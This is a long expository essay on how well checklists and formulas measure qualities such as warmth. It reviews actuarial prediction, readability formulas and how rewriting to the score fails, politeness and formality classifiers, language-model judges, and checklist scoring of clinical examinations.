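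The features can be subjective. For a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, Wittman made a scale of 30 items that staff scored from the patient's history and a psychiatric examination. The items ranged from ones close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to highly interpretive ones, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgement from earlier research. When the results by outcome that Grove and Meehl reproduce are combined across all 343 patients, the scale's predictions were correct for about 81% of patients and the psychiatrists' overall forecasts for about 45%.

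That result suggests that a rater could use items that take judgement to mark, such as "responds to the details this person gave". It doesn't support removing the judge, because the scale added up scores that the psychiatric staff gave.

### Weather and the price of Bordeaux

Wine is nearer to the qualities that Sibley had in mind. Ashenfelter (2007), in *Predicting the Quality and Prices of Bordeaux Wines*, predicted the auction price of mature red Bordeaux from the age of the vintage and three facts about the weather. He fitted the equation to 27 vintages from between 1952 and 1980:

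log price = constant + 0.0238 × age + 0.616 × growing-season temperature − 0.00386 × harvest rain + 0.00117 × winter rain

A temperature one degree Celsius higher goes with a price about 85% higher, and 100 millimetres less rain at harvest goes with a price about 47% higher. The equation accounted for 83% of the variation in log price between vintages, while age alone accounted for 21%.

Early buyers also overvalued the 1967 vintage, which entered the auction market in 1972 at roughly 50% more than the equation predicted from the weather. Its relative price then drifted down. In 1991 Ashenfelter predicted that the 1989 and 1990 vintages would be outstanding. Many professional wine writers disagreed, but by 2007 almost everyone accepted the prediction. A few famous vintages are much weaker evidence than a systematic comparison of the equation's predictions with the critics' would be.

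Price is also an imperfect measure of taste. Ashenfelter considered the 1989 and 1990 vintages better than the 1982, but the 1982 sold for two or three times as much. He suspected that buyers wanted it as a status symbol. His variables are causes of good wine rather than features a drinker tastes in it.

### Facts that a formula leaves out

Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that should override a formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are rare, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. In a checklist for warmth, the equivalent might be a condolence message that meets every item but gets the dead dog's name wrong.

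People tend to see too many reasons to override a formula. In a study that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and those who knew the formula's prediction tended to make it worse by adjusting it, though the result was only borderline statistically significant. It may be safer to decide in advance which facts can override the total.

The inputs to these formulas were also hard to manipulate. Burgess counted facts such as the nationality of a prisoner's father, winemakers cannot change the rainfall, and undergraduate grades take years to improve. The accuracy of these formulas therefore doesn't show how well a checklist works once people try to score well on it.

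### When the outcome is someone's impression

Most of this research compared how well experts and formulas predicted an outcome separate from the expert's judgement, such as a diagnosis. Warmth may have no such outcome. If a warm letter is one that readers in general find warm, no sum can be more accurate than their average impression, because that average is the standard. A sum could still predict the average better than a single reader does, since one reader's impression contains random error. The Oregon result is an example, because the outcome was the average rating from the faculty members who knew each student.

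Dawes also tried to predict how happy couples said they were by subtracting their rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. In the first group, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, while only 2 of the 30 happy couples did. Two later studies found correlations of 0.40 and 0.81. The higher correlation came from couples who rated their happiness after keeping count for days or weeks, and Dawes thought this order might explain it. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises asking about the relationship first. Similarly, if a rater completes a checklist before giving an overall rating, the checklist may influence that rating, and the two scores would then agree partly for that reason.

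*Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) provides more direct evidence. People at scientific conventions rated talks either as a whole or on five separate criteria. The separate ratings gave higher inter-rater reliability in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three. For posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Some of this gain is expected from averaging five numbers instead of relying on one, and higher reliability doesn't show that the five criteria captured what made a talk good.

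*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) came closer to testing that by comparing summed and overall ratings with people's own choices between pairs of colleges. Summed ratings matched the choices better than overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Participants still preferred to give overall ratings. Their task was also easier than judging a letter, because they were given four characteristics of each college, whereas a reader has to notice what makes a letter warm before adding up any scores.

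## Readability formulas and what they missed

A readability formula is an equation that estimates how hard a text is to read, usually from the length of its sentences and the length or rarity of its words. Doctors needed years of training to code the biopsies in Einhorn's study, but anyone can count words and syllables. Readability research therefore shows how well a formula can predict difficulty when measuring its inputs takes almost no judgement. It also shows what happens when people write to improve their score, which they can easily do by shortening sentences.

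### How researchers built the formulas

Nearly all readability formulas are regression equations, as Cunningham, Hiebert and Mesmer (2018) explain in *Investigating the validity of two widely used quantitative text tools*. Researchers take sample texts whose difficulty has already been measured, count features of each text, and find the weights that best reproduce the known difficulties. They then apply the equation to other texts.

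Researchers chose features partly by what they could count. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004) describes a 1935 study in which William Gray and Bernice Leary listed 228 things that affect how readable a book is. They concluded that content mattered most, slightly ahead of style, but they could not measure content, format or organization statistically. So they built their formula from five features of style, and it correlated with reading difficulty at 0.645.

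Later formulas were simpler. In 1948 Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall combined average sentence length with the percentage of words missing from a list of familiar ones. One more unfamiliar word in every hundred counts about as much as three more words in every sentence. In the same year Rudolf Flesch, a Viennese lawyer who had fled to New York from the Nazis, published *A new readability yardstick*, with the formula now known as Flesch Reading Ease:

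score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier texts. An extra word in every sentence lowers the score by about one point, and an extra syllable in every ten words lowers it by about 8.5. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch sets 60 as the minimum for plain English and gives average scores of 92 for comics, 52 for *Time*, 10 for a standard car insurance policy and minus 6 for the US tax code. He also published a companion formula for "human interest", which is closer to warmth. It used counts of personal words, such as names and pronouns, and of personal sentences, such as quotations and exclamations.

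Both 1948 formulas relied on the McCall–Crabbs lessons, a set of graded reading exercises for schools. Flesch's scores correlated at 0.70 with the 1925 edition and 0.64 with the 1950 edition. But decades later, William McCall told a researcher that the data behind the grade levels had been neither extensive nor checked for reliability, and that he hadn't known anyone was using the lessons to build formulas.

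Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) used a better measure for *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. They took 18 passages from US Navy training manuals, deleted every fifth word, and asked 531 sailors and other trainees to fill in the gaps, with nine passages each. This is called a cloze test. The trainees also took a standard reading test, which placed each of them at a school grade level. A passage's difficulty was the grade at which half the readers filled at least 35% of its gaps correctly. Regression then gave the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

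grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

### Scoring a message and scrambling it

Reply B to Biscuit's owner reads: "Oh, I'm so sorry. Fourteen years of Biscuit at the door, and now she's gone." It has two sentences, 15 words and 18 syllables, since Flesch counts a contraction as one word. That makes 7.5 words per sentence and 1.2 syllables per word:

206.835 − 1.015 × 7.5 − 84.6 × 1.2 = 97.7

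Suppose someone scrambles the words within each sentence: "Sorry so, oh I'm. Door the gone of and fourteen, she's Biscuit years at now." The score is still 97.7. Different weights would not help, because scrambling changes neither the words per sentence nor the syllables per word. Flesch gives "John loves Mary" a score of 92, and "Mary loves John" would get the same score.

A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a text is readable. But people rarely publish scrambled sentences, and among texts written to communicate, those with shorter words and sentences might still be easier to read.

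### How well the formulas predicted difficulty

Readability formulas often predict how difficult a text is. Chall (1996), defending the formulas in *Varying Approaches to Readability Measurement*, reports correlations with independent measures of difficulty of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the older formulas and close to 0.9 for some later ones. Even critics found the old counts useful. The psychologist Walter Kintsch and a colleague built a model of how readers connect the ideas in a text, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with what readers could recall. Its two strongest predictors were word frequency, a standard ingredient of readability formulas, and a new measure, the number of times a reader has to search memory for an earlier idea.

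Formulas also took little work to apply. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) reports that the US Navy added or revised about 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year. The Navy could not test every page on sailors, and expert judges disagreed about which texts were easier to understand. The Air Force required the narrative parts of the manuals for its C-5A transport plane to score no higher than tenth grade. Two thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents specified a formula score. Textbook publishers used formulas to meet demand for books at a given level, and some states would consider a series of reading books only if it met a formula's standard. In 2017, school tests in all fifty states still used one such tool, the Lexile.

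The correlations are high partly because researchers averaged readers' results by grade and included texts of very different difficulty, as Anderson and Davison (1986) point out in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*. In one study of this kind, text features explained 80 to 85% of the variation in difficulty. When other researchers repeated it with seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, the figure fell to between 20 and 40%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that Flesch–Kincaid and Lexile scores were poor at predicting differences in difficulty within any single grade band (a group of neighbouring grades) below university level. A teacher choosing between two books for one class needs to predict differences at least that small.

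Kincaid and colleagues describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. In their results, Flesch–Kincaid was that accurate for only 5 of the 18 passages, and its average error was about two grades, even though they had fitted the formula to those same passages. The formula rated the passage "When to Salute" at grade 9.3, but based on the trainees' answers, it was at grade 5.8, presumably because they already knew the material.

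*Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) makes the strongest published criticism of the formulas' record. It cites a review by George Klare, a leading readability researcher, in which only 39 of 65 studies found that formula scores correlated with readers' performance. Among studies that measured comprehension rather than reading speed, the proportion was only half. Klare also noted that journals were more likely to report positive results. These figures are hard to reconcile with Chall's, though much of the difference may come from the range of texts in each study and whether researchers averaged results across readers.

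### Difficulties that the counts leave out

Bruce and colleagues list causes of difficulty that formulas reflect only indirectly, if at all, including how well the ideas connect, how many inferences a reader has to make, and how much the reader already knows. Their best example is *Don't Forget the Bacon*, a children's book with a grade level of 2.7 on one formula. A boy's mother gives him a spoken shopping list, which he repeats to himself and gradually garbles. To follow the story, a reader must tell when he is rehearsing the list and when he is working out where it went wrong. Some fourth-graders find this hard, though nearly every word has one syllable.

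Word length is also only a rough guide to word difficulty. Anderson and Davison contrast "helplessness" and "unladylike", which a child can work out from their parts, with "tort" and "buffoon". A syllable count would rank "tort" among the easiest words in English because it has only one syllable.

Leaving out some causes of reading difficulty does little harm to a readability formula's predictions if those causes usually rise and fall with the features the formula counts. The omissions matter much more when someone edits a text to improve its score.

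### Rewriting texts to score better

Alice Davison, Robert Kantor and colleagues studied school reading passages that publishers had adapted to fit formulas. In one original, a burned tree will "heal its own wounds by growing new bark over the burned part". The adaptor ended the sentence after "wounds" and started a new one: "It will grow new bark over the burned part." This change raises the whole sentence's Reading Ease from 77 to 92 and lowers its Flesch–Kincaid level from 8.3 to 3.3. Bruce and colleagues object that, without the word "by", readers have to infer that growing bark is how the tree heals.

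That is a plausible account of why the new version may be harder, but it doesn't measure what readers understood. Duffy and U'Ren measured this in a series of experiments with Navy recruits. They rewrote each of eight passages from a standard reading test in three ways, with more familiar words, with only simple sentences, and with both. Making both changes lowered the average grade level from 11.5 to 5.5.

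In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before reading. Simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, but simpler sentences gave no significant benefit. Klare had suggested that extra reading time could hide the benefits of easier writing, so the second experiment put 571 recruits under heavy time pressure. Among the weakest readers, simpler words raised the share from 26.0% to 30.7%. The third experiment replaced the questions with a cloze test, and scores on the fully simplified passages were only 1.5 percentage points higher than on the originals.

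Only the fourth experiment found a sizeable benefit. Its 244 recruits did not know the questions in advance and could not look back at the passage. Simpler words improved weaker readers' performance by 13%, while stronger readers gained almost nothing. This change improved the formula score the least. Simplifying the sentences as well improved that score much further but reduced the benefit to readers.

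The questions may have been too crude to detect differences in difficulty. To check this, Duffy and U'Ren compared the eight passages with each other within each version. A negative correlation means that recruits answered fewer questions correctly on passages with higher grade levels.

| Version | Words per sentence | Average grade level | Correlation with correct answers, first experiment | Correlation with correct answers, fourth experiment |
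|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −0.77 | −0.84 |

Eight passages are too few for precise estimates, but in three of the four versions the formula predicted which passages recruits would find harder, and the questions were good enough to detect the difference. Even so, rewriting the same passages six grade levels lower hardly helped.

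### Indicators and causes

Both results make sense if long words and sentences mostly indicate difficulty rather than cause it. Their length would then help predict how hard a text is, but shortening them may do little to make it easier. Complicated ideas are hard to understand and also tend to need long sentences and unusual words. Duffy and U'Ren suggest another link, which is that a conscientious writer may choose simple words and also organize the material well and give examples.

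A small invented model shows how this works. Let I be the complexity of a text's ideas, L the length of its words and sentences, and D its difficulty for readers, with

L = I + e

D = I + f

Suppose that I has a standard deviation of 1, and that e and f are unrelated influences with standard deviations of 0.75. The correlation between L and D is then 1 / (1 + 0.75²) = 0.64, which matches the correlation for Flesch's formula on the 1950 lessons. If an editor lowers L by 2 in every text, all the scores improve but no text becomes easier, and the correlation is still 0.64. If only some editors lower L, the correlation falls, because L then depends partly on who edited the text.

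Real texts are less clear-cut. Simpler words did help weaker readers who had to remember what they read, and a reader who doesn't know most of the words in a passage will surely benefit from easier ones. But the experiments show that a formula's weights are a poor guide to how much each change will help.

Checklist items can be indicators too. Using a dead dog's name in a reply may correlate with warmth because people who have read a message closely tend to use the name. But a writer can insert "Biscuit" into a stock reply without reading the message closely, and a model trained to satisfy criteria may do something similar.

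### Whether formulas were ever meant to guide writers

Defenders reply that the formulas were never meant for this. Klare argued that they predict difficulty and that writers should not "write to the formula". He and his colleagues called the scores "rough guides". Chall says that most developers gave similar warnings, and quotes a 1937 warning that using word lists mechanically would lead to absurdities. Bruce and colleagues say that a formula should be used only if, among other conditions, the author was trying to communicate rather than to get a good score.

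This is a sound defence of using the formulas for prediction, but a less convincing account of how they were used. Flesch told writers whose scores were too low to "shorten the words and sentences until you get the score you want", and elsewhere to sprinkle full stops over the text. Laws and military contracts that set a required score gave writers a reason to follow that advice. Kincaid and colleagues noted that writers could easily cut sentences in two when a formula includes sentence length, but they kept the measure because it improved prediction. In a closely related formula, including it raised the correlation with difficulty from 0.65 to 0.75.

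Klare also thought that writers could use a formula as a check if they improved the text by other means, such as choosing familiar and concrete words. Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments to test this advice under the conditions he considered most favourable. But they applied it through strict rules, including a limit of two phrases per sentence, and a good editor might have done better. Davison and Kantor found that adaptations worked best when the adaptor wrote conscientiously and did not aim at a score. Chall's review of earlier research found that simpler words and sentences helped only when the changes were very large, or when the writer also improved things like organization.

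### Comparison with newer measures

Researchers can now ask a language model how readable a text is, or train a smaller model on human ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight traditional measures with people's judgements of plain-language summaries of complex documents. Most of the measures, including Flesch–Kincaid, correlated poorly with the judgements. The best language model reached a correlation of 0.56, and the language models were better than the traditional measures at detecting how much background knowledge a summary required.

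*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compares readability measures on five datasets using Kendall's rank correlation. Model-based measures beat traditional and psycholinguistic ones by up to 0.24, and the best correlation was 0.73. The Dale–Chall formula's correlations ranged in strength from 0.22 to 0.52, so its usefulness depended heavily on the kind of text.

Formulas still have some value. In *Towards Empowering Consumers through Sentence-level Readability Scoring in German ESG Reports* (2026), a study of company reports on environmental and social matters, they predicted people's ratings better than sentence length alone did. A model trained on the ratings had the smallest errors. A large language model was best at telling easy sentences from hard ones, but its scores were too low overall, and formulas came closer to the ratings. One short, simple sentence split the human raters because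 understanding it depended on the sentences before it, which the raters had but the models did not.

*Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) describes a more basic limit. It derives the result in its title by assuming that a text's words come from a mixture of topics, each with its own vocabulary. Under that assumption, a long text about kidney disease will score as harder than one about football, however well the author explains it. Real authors can choose plainer words within a topic, so the result is a tendency of the formula, not an exact law.

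All these comparisons use people's ratings of difficulty, whereas Kincaid and colleagues measured what readers could do with a text. Raters can make the same error as the formulas if long words look hard to them. Cunningham and colleagues ask how anyone could check such judgements if researchers preferred them to readers' performance. A language model that agrees closely with the ratings may have learned what people think is hard to read, and only a comprehension test can show whether those people are right.

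## Counting the linguistic markers of politeness and formality

Languages have set forms for some parts of tone, including many for politeness and formality. English speakers soften requests with "please" and "would you mind", and they avoid contractions in official letters. Programs that counted words and grammatical features came fairly close to human judgements of politeness and formality years before large language models were available.

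### Rating and coding requests

Most research on politeness starts from a theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978. In this theory, everyone has a public self-image, or face. People want others to like them (positive face) and want to be free from imposition (negative face). A request threatens negative face. A speaker can make the request bluntly ("Send me the file"), which Brown and Levinson call bald on-record. Positive politeness adds friendliness or praise, and negative politeness plays down the imposition ("Sorry to bother you, but could you send the file?"). An off-record speaker only hints ("I can't find that file anywhere"). Speakers need more politeness when the listener has more power, when the two are less close, and when the request is larger.

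*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) looked for these strategies in requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request had two sentences, the second a question. Five raters living in the United States judged each of 4,353 requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange. They imagined that a co-worker had emailed them the request, and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". The researchers put the raters' scores on a common scale and averaged them, so an average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7.

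A program then searched the Wikipedia requests for 20 markers. For ten of them, the table shows the average politeness of the requests that contained the marker and the share of those requests that were among the politest quarter.

| Marker | Example | Average politeness | In politest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 | 78% |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 | 70% |
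| "By the way" | "By the way, where did you find" | 0.63 | 58% |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could/Would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can/Will you" | 0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 | 17% |
| Stressing facts | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |
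| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

Requests with "please" in mid-sentence were more polite than average, while those that began a sentence with it were less polite than average. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest that an opening "please" usually introduces a command, which can make the word seem insincere. In mid-sentence it often follows "could you", so some of the average politeness score of 0.49 is probably due to "could" rather than "please", but the averages don't separate their effects.

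A "Says please" checklist item would therefore give the same credit to requests that people hear very differently. Using a separate item for each position of the word solves the problem. This reversal is regular enough to write down, unlike the effects of Sibley's pale colour, but someone has to discover each such reversal before the list can include it.

### How close the classifiers came to people

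The researchers next trained two classifiers to tell the politest quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. The simpler one used a bag of words, which records the words in a request but not their order. The other added the markers. For comparison, three new people rated each request, and the researchers checked whether their average rating was above zero for the politest quarter and below zero for the least polite. Guessing would be right half the time.

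| Percentage correct | Trained and tested on Wikipedia | Trained and tested on Stack Exchange | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on Stack Exchange | Trained on Stack Exchange, tested on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 79.8 | 74.5 | 64.2 | 72.2 |
| Words and markers | 83.8 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| People | 86.7 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 86.7 |

When trained and tested on the same site, the better classifier came within three percentage points of human accuracy. On a site it had not been trained on, it was 11 to 13 points behind, so part of what it had learned was specific to the training site. Adding the markers raised accuracy by three or four points in every test, but most of the accuracy came from single words.

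The test also left out the middle half of the requests, where people disagreed. In the least polite quarter of Wikipedia requests, all five original raters put the request on the same side of their sliders 62% of the time. In the two middle quarters they did so only 8% and 3% of the time, so there was hardly any shared human judgement for a classifier to match.

### The F-score

The best-known count for formality is the F-score. *Formality of Language* (Heylighen and Dewaele, 1999) bases it on the theory that people write formally to avoid being misunderstood by readers who don't share their situation. "I'll see him tomorrow" makes sense only to someone who knows who is speaking, about whom, and on what day. A formal version would supply the names and the date.

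Pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections tend to depend on the situation (verbs because their tense refers to a particular time). Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles depend on it less. The formula adds the second group and subtracts the first, with each frequency as a percentage of all the words:

F = (noun + adjective + preposition + article − pronoun − verb − adverb − interjection + 100) / 2

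Take two ways of consoling Biscuit's owner. "I'm so sorry your dog died" has seven words if "I'm" counts as two. One is a noun, one an adjective, two are pronouns, two are verbs and one is an adverb:

F = (14.3 + 14.3 + 0 + 0 − 28.6 − 28.6 − 14.3 − 0 + 100) / 2 = 28.6

"I am sorry for the loss of your dog", the opening of reply A, has nine words, with two nouns, one adjective, two prepositions, one article, two pronouns and one verb:

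F = (22.2 + 11.1 + 22.2 + 11.1 − 22.2 − 11.1 − 0 − 0 + 100) / 2 = 66.7

The second sentence is more formal, mainly because it replaces "died" with "the loss of". But Heylighen and Dewaele warn that a reliable score needs a few hundred words, and that single sentences are only illustrations. They also say scores are comparable only within one language.

On large samples, the F-score ranks kinds of text largely as expected. In Dutch, newspapers scored 68, scientific texts 66, novels 52 and the speech of people without a degree 40. In statistical analyses of texts and speech in seven languages, some by other researchers, a contrast similar to the one the F-score measures was the largest single source of variation in style.

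### What people hear as formal

*Formality in mediated and non-mediated discourse* (2022) argues that any automatic measure of formality should start from a holistic definition informed by how people interpret language. Pavlick and Tetreault (2016) had taken roughly that approach in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*. They gave raters only a brief description of formal language, encouraged them to follow their instincts, and averaged five ratings per sentence on a scale from −3 to 3. Their dataset, including sentences an earlier researcher had collected in the same way, had about 11,000 sentences from news, blogs, emails and the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers.

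The intraclass correlation for the mean of five raters was 0.83 for emails, 0.79 for Yahoo Answers, 0.58 for blogs and 0.39 for news. For a single rater, the equivalent figures are about 0.49 for emails and 0.11 for news, where most sentences are similarly formal. Some sentences also mix formal and informal language. In an email to a governor, one writer said that whoever was responsible had "at least one vote to go to hell", and the sentence's five ratings ranged from −3 to 3.

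The F-score did poorly on single sentences, as its inventors had warned. Its rank correlation with the ratings was between 0.16 and 0.35, depending on the source of the sentences, compared with 0.41 to 0.63 for the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. Two of the study's examples show why. Raters gave −3.0 to "(LOL) jus kidding...the answer to your question is GAS PRICES!!!" and −2.2 to "He bought and bought and never stopped." Counted by hand, the F-scores are about 55 and 14, so the formula, which ignores slang, capitals and exclamation marks, puts the sentences in the opposite order.

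Pavlick and Tetreault's own model used eleven groups of features and reached correlations ranging from 0.48 for news to 0.75 for emails. Words and short phrases were among the best predictors for every type of text, and alone achieved at least 84% of the full model's correlation. Capitals and punctuation mattered most for Yahoo Answers. A model trained on news did much worse on Yahoo Answers, presumably because professional editors had already corrected the capitals and punctuation in its training sentences.

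The researchers also asked people to rewrite 1,000 informal sentences more formally. In a sample of 100, people had changed capitals in half the sentences, changed punctuation in 39%, and written out contractions in 16%. The model picked the rewritten version as the more formal one 88% of the time, but the Flesch–Kincaid grade was right only 57% of the time. Grade level had predicted formality across different sentences, but it wasn't much of a guide to what makes a given sentence more formal. Sentence length had the same limitation with reading difficulty. Changing capitals and writing out contractions, however, seem to be part of writing formally, which may be why formality suits a feature list better than readability does.

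### Language models as judges

Large language models are now more accurate than these classifiers on clear cases. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) tested GPT-4o on sentences that human raters had scored above 2.5 or below −2.5 for formality. GPT-4o labelled 98% of them correctly, compared with 91% for a classifier trained for the task. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025), human judgements matched trained classifiers' labels in 183 of 185 cases for formality and 182 of 185 for politeness.

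Finer judgements are less reliable. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found that unconventional spelling affected GPT-5's ratings much more than people's. Even without a checklist, then, a model may give one visible marker more weight than readers do.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used a language model to sort remarks into Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies. The model agreed with the researchers on 91% of 43 sentences written to show a particular strategy, but it matched human labels on only 70% of 135 remarks about someone's performance, such as a recital. It identified all 31 blunt remarks but only one of the 14 indirect ("off-record") ones.

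The people who labelled those remarks knew what each speaker privately thought, but the model had only the words. "It was interesting" is an off-record criticism if the speaker would have given the performance 0 out of 3, and may be sincere otherwise. Neither a list of the remark's features nor a better reader could have determined the speaker's opinion from the words alone.

### Polite words and hostile intentions

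Gratitude was the strongest marker of politeness on Wikipedia, but thanks can also be sarcastic. One of Pavlick and Tetreault's examples of a formal but sarcastic post begins "Thank you for bringing to my attention", then expresses relief that the solar system is not part of a house brick. Sarcastic and insulting posts were less formal on average, but the correlations were only −0.25 and −0.22. The correlation between formality and politeness was just 0.14, so a rubric that substitutes one for the other will often be wrong.

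Mock politeness is what linguists call polite wording with an impolite meaning. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) asked six language models to sort 100 Chinese dialogues into polite, impolite and mock polite. With no definitions or examples, the models were right 72% to 86% of the time. The researchers analysed one model's errors and found that it often mistook mock politeness for real politeness.

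Newer models are better at naming the category. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on lines from a Chinese television drama about an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment implies that he may not be the father. The Empress understands at once, while a less astute consort takes it as praise. GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 89.6% of such lines as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly rude, but scored only 58.4% when asked to describe how each listener would react.

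Written definitions of mock politeness gave mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the definitions raised one model's accuracy from 86% to 91% but lowered GPT-5.1's from 81% to 78%. Kang and colleagues found that a textbook definition made all three models they tried 5 to 16 percentage points worse. An expert's comments on the particular scene raised one of those models from 65.7% to 85.2%, but the comments contained much of the interpretation the model was supposed to supply.

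### Power, culture and language

The raters all imagined that a co-worker had sent the Wikipedia requests, so their scores can't show how the same words might sound curt from a new intern but ordinary from a manager. Power also changes how people write. Wikipedia editors who later won election as administrators had been politer than candidates who lost. The classifier placed 30% of the winners' requests in the politest quarter, compared with 22% of the losers'. After the elections, the winners became less polite and the losers became more polite. The counts thus predicted election results in addition to politeness ratings, although considerate editors may win votes for other reasons.

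One remedy is to score how well a text's formality fits its situation. *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)* (2026) proposes estimating how formal a text is and how formal it should be, then comparing the two with some allowance for deviation. The paper applies this only to Polish emails, as an illustration. Estimating how formal a text should be is harder than estimating how formal it is, because it requires a judgement about the people involved.

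How polite a marker sounds also varies by country. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reports that Americans often avoid "please", particularly when one person has power over the other, while Britons use it routinely. British students write deferentially in emails to university staff, while Australian students write as if to equals. According to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), Japanese speakers often begin a request with a brief apology. Weights based on American ratings would probably overrate the politeness of such an apology.

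Language-model judges don't yet solve this problem. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's formality scores correlated with human ratings at 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but at 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 texts in each language. People also agreed with each other less in Hebrew than in English, which may explain part of the gap.

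Korean verb endings mark how formally a speaker is addressing the listener. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether in-car assistants kept to the level of formality their makers had chosen. Language-model judges confused two neighbouring polite levels. Their agreement with human judges rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when the researchers added a program that checked the ending of every sentence, failed any reply with a wrong one, and sent the rest to the language models. A wrong ending can rule out the required level, just as Sibley's pale blue and grey could rule out garishness, but the right endings don't guarantee that a reply is considerate.

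### Politeness that reads as cold

Formal and polite wording can also create distance. Heylighen and Dewaele describe formal style as detached, and cite a study in which people used more nouns and fewer verbs when talking to someone they disliked. On that evidence, the higher F-score of "I am sorry for the loss of your dog" could mean that it consoles less well, even though nothing in it is impolite.

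*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) found a similar tendency in language models. The models relied heavily on negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness, even where people prefer to build rapport. Human evaluators still preferred the models' replies to ones written by people. Because the evaluators compared whole replies, we can't tell whether they liked the negative politeness or tolerated it because the replies were better in other ways. Studies of empathy test more directly whether readers feel cared for.

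## Clinical examinations marked by checklist and by overall rating

Many medical schools have an examiner score the same performance twice, once with a checklist and once with an overall rating. They do this in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format from the 1970s in which candidates move through a series of timed stations, with the same instructions for everyone. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes a typical examination as having around ten stations, often of five to ten minutes each. A candidate might stitch a wound at one station, then interview a standardized patient at the next, usually an actor trained to play the same patient for every candidate. The examiner ticks off items such as washing hands and checking the patient's name, and often adds a global rating such as fail, borderline or pass.

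Some examinations use the two methods for different skills. *Exploring the introduction of entrustment rating scales* describes an OSCE in which a checklist of clinical skills counts for 70% of the mark, and ratings of empathy, structure, verbal expression and non-verbal expression count for the other 30%. The pass mark is 60%, so a student who averaged 86% on the checklist would pass even with zero for communication. Critics of OSCE checklists similarly worry that a candidate can miss something essential at a single station and still collect enough marks to pass it.

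### Experienced doctors with low checklist scores

The best-known evidence against checklists in medicine is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999). It compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each person interviewed two standardized patients, for 15 minutes each, at psychiatry stations. The family physicians had the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, describe an earlier eight-station psychiatry examination in which residents had higher global ratings than clerks but similar checklist scores.

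The usual explanation is that experts ask fewer, better-chosen questions. A beginner with an unfamiliar problem works through everything in order, while an experienced doctor recognizes a pattern from a few answers and goes straight to the questions that will confirm it or rule it out. If the checklist gives a point for each question, the doctor loses marks for skipping unnecessary ones. A doctor who skipped a question because the answer was already clear also gets the same score for that item as a student who never thought of it.

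Suppose a checklist has 20 questions, and a clerk asks 16 of them while a physician reaches the right diagnosis with nine. The clerk scores 80% and the physician 45%. If the clerk's 16 include the physician's nine, no set of positive weights can put the physician ahead, just as none could put reply B to Biscuit's owner ahead. Simple sums predict well when more of each component always means more of the quality. That isn't true here, because students ask more questions as they learn what to ask, but doctors ask fewer as they learn what they can leave out.

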